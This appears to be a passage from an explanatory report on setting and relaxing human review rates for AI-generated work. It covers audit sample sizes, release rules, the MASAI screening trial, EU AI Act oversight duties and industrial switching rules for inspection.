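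The experiment supports the prediction that too much trust makes review faster and worse, but it gives less support to the formula for checking time. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. However, in 96% of these reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than increasing the number gradually with the error rate. Since nine lookups always exposed the error, the experiment also couldn't test whether escaped errors stay constant as a model improves.

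Lijo, an independent researcher working alone, tested one reviewing model on one kind of task, with planted errors and explicit prices. The results don't directly measure how people behave, and people may not know what an error costs. The formulas also depend on there being one error per draft and no false alarms. When Lijo replaced the memoryless search with other patterns, the formula for checking time failed, but too much trust still never led to slower or better work. The mathematical model is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change's effect than for setting exact checking times.

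### Why reviewers may check too little

Even reviewers who know the true error rate may check less than the organisation would want. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who weigh their own effort against their own losses from a mistake. If an escaped error loses the organisation 600 minutes but loses the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's threshold in Lijo's model is 5/50, or 10%, instead of the organisation's 0.85%. A reviewer following that 10% threshold would check nothing from a model that is wrong 2.5% of the time.

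Self-correction makes this problem more likely, because it leaves more outputs with an error risk below the reviewer's threshold for checking but above the organisation's. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI system can lower the value of some workers' output for this reason. They also find that small differences in checking ability can move workers abruptly from careful checking to none. An organisation that relies on reviewers' discretion should therefore give them a reason to care about missed errors, or set a minimum level of checking itself.

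Overload has a similar effect. Each minute spent on one output delays everything else in the queue, which adds to the cost of review. If the delay doubles that cost, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.85% to about 1.7%. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold for checking a draft rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers therefore skipped doubtful drafts that they would have checked when the queue was shorter.

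This may be part of why scrutiny declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where the volume of code outgrew the number of reviewers.

### Setting separate rates

When outputs look equally risky, the expected-loss rule implies reviewing all of them or none, because if one review is worth more than it costs, so is the next. Reviewing a random 25% makes sense as an audit, or when there are too few reviewers, but it is rarely the best way to prevent losses. Reviewing only some outputs works better when the organisation can pick out the riskier ones.

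Separate rates for different tasks should therefore reflect three things:

- **Stakes** determine the loss. Lonkar suggests assigning each field to one of five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, according to its use. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a filing deadline.
- **Reversibility** lowers the loss only if someone notices the error in time. Suppose an error does $5,000 of lasting harm unless someone undoes it for $50. If people notice 90% of such errors in time, the average loss is $545. If nobody can undo the error, it is $5,000.
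- **External checks** lower the error rate for the faults they cover. In one of Lonkar's examples, software reads a payroll payment as money received, and a check of the running balance exposes the mistake. The same check could not show that the payment had gone to the wrong employee. Lonkar recommends sending an output to a person whenever such a check fails or cannot run.

The table applies these ideas to an invented software company that makes 1,000 changes a month.

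| Type of change | Changes | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss per escaped error | Loss one review prevents | Cost of a review | Routine review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent changes to customer data | 50 | 1% | 40% | $50,000 | $200 | $60 | 100% |
| Payments and access rights | 100 | 2% | 40% | $20,000 | $160 | $60 | 100% |
| New features that are easy to withdraw | 400 | 5% | 40% | $1,000 | $20 | $30 | 25%, the riskiest |
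| Code moved to a new system, with thorough existing tests | 150 | 0.5% | 30% | $2,000 | $3 | $30 | Audit only |
| Internal reports | 300 | 8% | 50% | $100 | $4 | $15 | Audit only |

On average, reviewing a new feature costs more than it saves. But suppose the company can identify a riskier quarter of these changes, perhaps from their size or the parts of the program they affect, and 12% of that group are wrong. Reviewing one of them would prevent an average of $48 in losses, compared with only about $11 for the rest, which have an error rate of 2.7%.

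Under this plan, people review 250 of the 1,000 changes. Those reviews cost $12,000 and prevent $30,800 of loss. Reviewing a random 250 would prevent about $8,900, and reviewing all 1,000 would prevent $35,650 but cost $30,000. Most of the benefit of full review comes from a quarter of the changes, although they are not the ones most likely to be wrong. Internal reports have the highest error rate but get no routine review, while changes to customer data have one of the lowest and get full review.

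Each row still mixes several error classes, so the company should calculate the loss that review prevents separately for slips, misread tasks and omissions, and add the results. If self-correction lowers a row's error rate mainly by removing slips, the review rate for that row may hardly need to change.

Relying on flags to find risky outputs also has limits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-benefit payments in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25. When the AI flagged all such errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because it could find kinds of error that the AI never flagged.

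### Where the law sets a minimum

Some uses require human oversight no matter how rarely the model is wrong. The clearest general rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* guide lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and safety components in transport.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

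Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" and sets no general review rate. A lower error rate could therefore justify a lighter procedure, but not removing people's ability to intervene or assigning oversight to someone without the time or authority to do it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That is a review rate of 100% for identifications that lead to action. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

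These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives delays in technical standards as one reason. High-risk systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

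## What evidence should come before a cut in review, and what should reverse it?

The review rates in the previous section all depended on error rates, most of which were invented. Before an organisation cuts review, it has to measure the model's error rate on the organisation's own work, because neither a benchmark nor a developer can provide that figure.

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) show how much the error rate can depend on the tasks. They used two AI models to answer questions about companies' financial reports, check the answers and revise them. After ten rounds, 11.4% of the answers were wrong. The same models got 21.5% wrong on a harder selection of questions from the same benchmark.

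A benchmark can also misgrade answers. Cho and Sun found that the official grading program sometimes mishandled minus signs, units and precision. They also dropped 377 of 8,872 questions because they could not reliably establish the right answer. That is over 4% of the questions, too much uncertainty to tell whether a model is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Developers' claims are often even less specific. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws pass doesn't include either model's rate. Lijo concludes that only evidence from checking a model's work can justify leaving that work unchecked, whatever the model's leaderboard rank.

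### How many clean audits are enough?

Suppose a share q of outputs is wrong, and auditors check n outputs picked at random. If they catch every error, the chance that they find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that n clean audits leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

**q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 clean audits, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%.

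In the earlier example of an error that wastes ten hours, checking stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. Lijo calculates that showing the rate is below this level takes 352 audits with no errors found. If the true rate were 0.85%, that result would occur only one time in twenty.

Even a good model can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.4%, less than half the threshold, the chance of 352 clean audits is only 24%. The organisation could still cut review after finding one error, but that error raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so it would need about 560 audits with no more than one error. It should fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed before it starts, because continuing until the results look good enough gives the model extra chances to pass by luck.

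Auditors also miss errors. If they catch a share d of the wrong outputs, each audit finds an error with probability q·d, and the rule of three limits only that product. The bound on the error rate itself is therefore about

**3/(n·d)**

If auditors catch 50% of errors, an organisation needs 706 clean audits to show that the error rate is below 0.85%. If they catch 20%, it needs 1,766, five times as many as if they caught every error. The organisation therefore has to measure the catch rate, for example by planting errors in some of the audited outputs. Making each audit more thorough may take less work than doing five times as many.

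A single catch rate for all errors can hide a low catch rate for the ones that matter most. In the earlier invented example, omissions affected 0.5% of outputs and caused most of the loss, but reviewers caught only a fifth of them. Auditors who caught omissions at the same rate would have a 70% chance of finding none in 352 outputs. They need a method aimed at omissions, such as checking each output against a list of requirements, and a sample large enough to detect errors that rare.

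Rare types of work also need their own samples. The invented software company made 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 were permanent changes to customer data. A random sample of 352 changes would include about 18 of those, and even if all 18 audits were clean, an error rate of 15% would still be plausible. At the costs given for that company, reviewing these changes is worthwhile unless fewer than 0.3% are wrong. Showing that the error rate is that low would take about 1,000 clean audits by perfect auditors, or 20 months of such changes. If auditors caught only 40% of errors, as in the example, it would take more than four years. The company will probably never have enough evidence to stop reviewing these changes, but there are so few that it loses little by continuing.

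### Approving a rule for releasing answers

Audits can establish the error rate of a whole stream of outputs. An organisation that wants to release only the outputs that pass an automated check needs the error rate among the outputs that pass. Cho and Sun provide a way to measure this for workflows in which one model, the generator, proposes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer using the verifier's feedback.

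A release rule has two settings: the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. In the financial study, Cho and Sun considered scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and limits of one to ten rounds, which makes 30 possible rules. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The organisation sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers (here 5%) and the highest acceptable risk of approving a rule that breaks this limit (10%).
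2. It runs the workflow on pilot tasks, assigning one of the three scores to each task at random, until an answer reaches that score or ten rounds have passed.
3. An expert judges every answer that passes. The pilot ends after a set number of judgements.
4. For each rule, a program counts the answers the rule would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if 5% of such answers were wrong.
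5. The program approves a rule only if that chance is very small. It sets a stricter standard than it would for a single rule, because one of 30 bad rules could easily look good by luck.
6. Among the approved rules, the organisation uses the one that released the largest share of tasks. If the program approves none, people handle everything.

When the expert finds no errors, step 4 is the same calculation as the rule of three. A rule tested alone needs 45 clean judgements to meet the 5% limit at a 10% risk. With 30 rules in the test, 88 clean judgements are enough for a rule that allows all ten rounds.

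It might seem that more rounds of revision would make the released answers more reliable. Cho and Sun prove that allowing more rounds never reduces the share of answers released, but that the error rate among them can rise or fall. Suppose m rounds release a share r of tasks with an error rate of e, and one more round releases a further share w with an error rate of θ. The new error rate is the weighted average

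**(r·e + w·θ) / (r + w)**

Another round of revision lowers the error rate among released answers only if the newly released answers are more accurate than the earlier ones. They may well be less accurate, because the tasks still open after the first round tend to be harder, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to get past the verifier. On the harder questions, with a required score of 0.90, one round released 31.7% of answers, of which 13.5% were wrong. A second round raised the share released to 62.9% and the error rate to 14.4%, even though revision made the answers more accurate overall.

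With a required score of 1.00, extra rounds of revision helped. The share of answers released rose from 2.2% after one round to 18.3% after ten, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 6.3% to 1.5%. An organisation therefore needs people to judge released answers to tell whether more revision makes them safer.

On the full set of questions, the average share released without review rose from 2.50% after 1,000 expert judgements to 24.17% after 5,000, although the models did not change. The share rose because the procedure approved a release rule more often, in 3 of 30 repetitions after 1,000 judgements and 29 of 30 after 5,000. The rule was the same each time and required a perfect score within ten rounds. It released answers to 250 of the 1,000 test questions, and three were wrong, so the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. With three errors in 250,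 the true rate could plausibly be about 3%, which is still within the 5% limit.

Simpler rules that relied on the verifier alone did badly. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive perfect scores automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

Approving a workflow takes more judgements when its error rate is close to the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a workflow 5 percentage points below the limit needed 600 judgements, and one 1 point below needed 16,300. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and they prove that no other method can avoid this by running the AI more often. On the harder questions, the procedure approved nothing at the 5% limit even after 800 judgements, although the best rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time.

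A cut in review can therefore take a long time to save work overall. If judging a pilot answer takes as much work as reviewing one later, a pilot of 5,000 judgements that lets a quarter of tasks skip review starts to save work only after 20,000 more tasks. The case for approving a cut is strongest for high volumes of similar work.

The guarantee also depends on the experts always being right. If they miss half the errors, a rule approved at a 5% error rate could be wrong 10% of the time. In the financial study, the "expert judgements" came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, with AI help and some checking by a researcher. The generator also had its reasoning turned off, so the percentages are weak evidence about reasoning models, although the procedure would work with any model.

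### Testing the cut in a randomised trial

Judging pilot answers tests the AI's work, but a cut in review also changes how people work. A randomised trial can test both together. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

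According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI-supported method reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, a rise of 29%.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

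The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The confidence interval ended at an 18% rise, so the method passed. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result under both methods.

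*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, which found no sign that detection had declined. Under both methods, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports replacing two human readings with one for lower-risk examinations, but it provides no evidence about removing human readers entirely.

The software is also very different from a reasoning model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in images. It performs one fixed task, producing a score and marked areas. A reasoning model produces open-ended work that can go wrong in many ways, and it may give persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer. Later diagnoses also reveal many screening errors, but nobody may ever notice that a report left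 out an important point.

Organisations can still copy the trial's design by randomly assigning outputs to the old or new level of review and having auditors examine the finished work from both groups. Lijo recommends a similar comparison for measuring the time AI saves, with auditors who don't know which group the work came from. If about 2% of outputs contain an error that review missed under either level of review, an organisation would need to audit roughly 2,400 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 3%. MASAI needed far more people because interval cancers are so rare.

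### Why audits have to continue

All this evidence describes past outputs. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits and current confidence scores alone cannot guarantee today's error rate. Every record an organisation has could look the same whether none or all of today's unchecked decisions are wrong. The organisation also needs fresh audits and an assumption about how fast the error rate could rise between them.

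Deng builds that assumption into the number of audits. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate, ρ the amount by which the rate might have risen since the audits, and δ the acceptable risk of approving a rate above the limit. The number of clean audits needed is then

**ln δ / ln(1 − (α − ρ))**

With a limit of 0.85%, a 5% risk and no possible rise, this again gives 352 clean audits. If the audits are two months old on average and the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, they have to show a rate below 0.65%, which takes about 460 clean audits. If the rate could have risen by 0.85 points since the audits, no number of them would be enough.

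Auditing uses staff time that automation is supposed to save. Deng simulated this trade-off on online payment records. A conventional machine-learning model scored each payment for fraud, and the system could approve payments automatically if audits showed that fewer than 2% of those approved were fraudulent. Audit results arrived after three days. The total review rates in this table are Deng's, and the two columns before them are calculated from those totals and the audit rates.

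| Share of automated decisions audited | Payments that people had to decide | Audits of automated decisions | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Auditing only 5% of automated decisions saved audit time but left too little evidence to automate some payments, so people had to decide more of them. Above 10%, additional audits took more time than they saved. The best rate will differ elsewhere. On two other sets of financial records, with no delay in audit results, an audit rate of 20% led to the least work.

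Old evidence became much less useful once Deng allowed for a rising fraud rate. With an audit rate of 10%, the system automated 84.4% of payments if the fraud rate among approved payments could not rise. Allowing for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day reduced this to 53.0%, and 0.05 points a day reduced it to 5.4%. The audits and delays were simulated, and fraudsters may change their behaviour faster than a company's ordinary work changes. But a software team may wait weeks for a bug to appear, so its evidence could also be old by the time it arrives.

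Audits have to include outputs that the model did not flag, since errors in confident answers may be the most likely to go undetected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, described earlier, simulated the review of food-benefit cases. Under its main assumptions, reviewing only flagged cases brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised the number to 26. Ordinary review alone, aimed at the riskiest cases, brought 25 to the target but typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

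Flags have this limit because the AI sees only the case file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the file may contain no sign of the missing income. American states already measure such errors by auditing a random sample of households each month. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the people again and collect new information. An audit of a reasoning model's work may also have to go beyond the output, for example by asking the customer what they wanted.

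### Rules for relaxing and restoring review

Factories have long used rules that reduce inspection after good results and restore it after bad ones. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, traces these rules for continuous production to a plan that Harold Dodge published in 1943. Under Dodge's plan, inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number, i, of good ones in a row. They then check only a random fraction, f, of items until they find a faulty one, after which they check every item again.

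If a share p of items is faulty, the average share that inspectors check is

**F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)**

When inspectors catch and replace every faulty item they check, the faulty items that escape make up p(1 − F) of all items. Reviewers with a catch rate of d react only to the errors they find, so p·d replaces p in the formula for F, and the share that escapes becomes p(1 − F·d). The table shows the results for a plan that requires 100 clean reviews in a row and then samples 10%.

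| Error rate before review | Reviewed, catch rate 100% | Escaped errors, catch rate 100% | Reviewed, catch rate 20% | Escaped errors, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% | 11% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 12% | 0.98% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 14% | 1.94% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 23% | 4.77% |

If reviewers catch every error, the plan adjusts the amount of review to the model's error rate. A model that is wrong 5% of the time seldom gets through 100 reviews without an error, so people review almost all of its outputs. Whatever the model's error rate, the errors that reach users never exceed about 1.1% of outputs. If reviewers catch only a fifth of errors, the plan usually stays at the lower level of review even when the model is often wrong, and gives users almost no protection. An organisation should therefore measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it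 adopts such a plan.

The 1.1% limit also requires a steady error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still guarantees a limit when the rate changes, but in this example the limit rises to 8.2%, using the formula Hryniewicz gives, (1 − f)/(1 + i·f). This worst case would occur if every item were faulty during sampling and none during full inspection. That is very unlikely, but a model that changes soon after an organisation relaxes review could come somewhat closer to it.

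Returning to full inspection after a single fault can be disruptive. In a later version of Dodge's plan, inspectors continue sampling after one fault and restore full inspection only if they soon find another. In a further version, they also check the next four items in case production has suddenly worsened. Other plans reduce sampling in several steps as good results accumulate.

For products that arrive in batches, the international standard is ISO 2859-1. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts how an inspector moves between levels:

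| Current level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inspectors reject 2 batches out of 5 or fewer in a row | Tightened |
| Tightened | They accept 5 batches in a row | Normal |
| Normal | A running score of results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | They reject 1 batch | Normal |
| Tightened | They reject 5 batches | Inspection stops |

ISO's sampling standard allows reduced inspection only after a long good record and withdraws it after one rejected batch. The same rule makes sense for AI output, at least where missing an error is much worse than doing an extra review. The latest edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), adds rules for skipping some batches altogether once a producer and its product have qualified. The standard also applies beyond factory goods, and the previous edition (ISO, 1999) listed data, records and administrative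 procedures among its uses.

### What should bring review back

The 2026 standard applies to one producer using one production process, and inspectors have to treat each process separately. The American military standard *MIL-STD-1916* requires a return to full inspection when production conditions or the product's configuration change, even if nobody has found a fault. For a reasoning model, the closest equivalent to such a change is a new model version. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the generator and verifier stay fixed, so a new version of either requires a new approval. Changing the model's instructions, tools or reasoning effort can matter just as much.

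Even an update that improves a model can make old evidence misleading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of cancers found at screening that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers, which had escaped screening, that received it stayed at about 45%. An organisation that updated its model because of the first result might wrongly expect fewer errors to escape.

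The error rate can also rise when the model stays the same but the tasks change. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If difficult tasks grow from 5% to 20% of the total, the overall error rate almost doubles, from 1.45% to 2.8%. People tend to give a trusted model harder work, so a successful cut in review could cause this shift. The organisation should track the mix of tasks and restore review for any new type of task until it has audited enough examples.

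A newly discovered class of error raises doubts about every earlier audit. If auditors were not looking for missing security checks, for example, hundreds of clean audits may provide almost no evidence of how common such omissions are. Keeping the audited outputs lets the organisation recheck them for the new error and find out how long it has gone undetected. Until then, the organisation should review all outputs in which that error could do serious harm.

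Review should also resume after one severe failure, even if the average error rate is still acceptable. A single error in 352 audits raises the plausible error rate from 0.85% to about 1.3%, which might not justify a change if the error were minor. But if the error exposed customers' medical records, the expected loss from another such failure could exceed the cost of reviewing every similar output. The model may also make the same mistake consistently. Full review of that type of work should continue until the organisation has found the cause, searched for other cases and completed a new run of clean audits.

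These rules work only if reviewers are available when needed. In Deng's main simulation of online payments, people had to review 24.1% of payments on average, but more than 30% on about one day in eleven and 38% or more on the worst 1% of days. A company with only enough staff for the average day would have had to delay payments or skip reviews on days that required more. An organisation that cuts review should therefore decide in advance who will do the extra work and which outputs will wait if there are too few reviewers.
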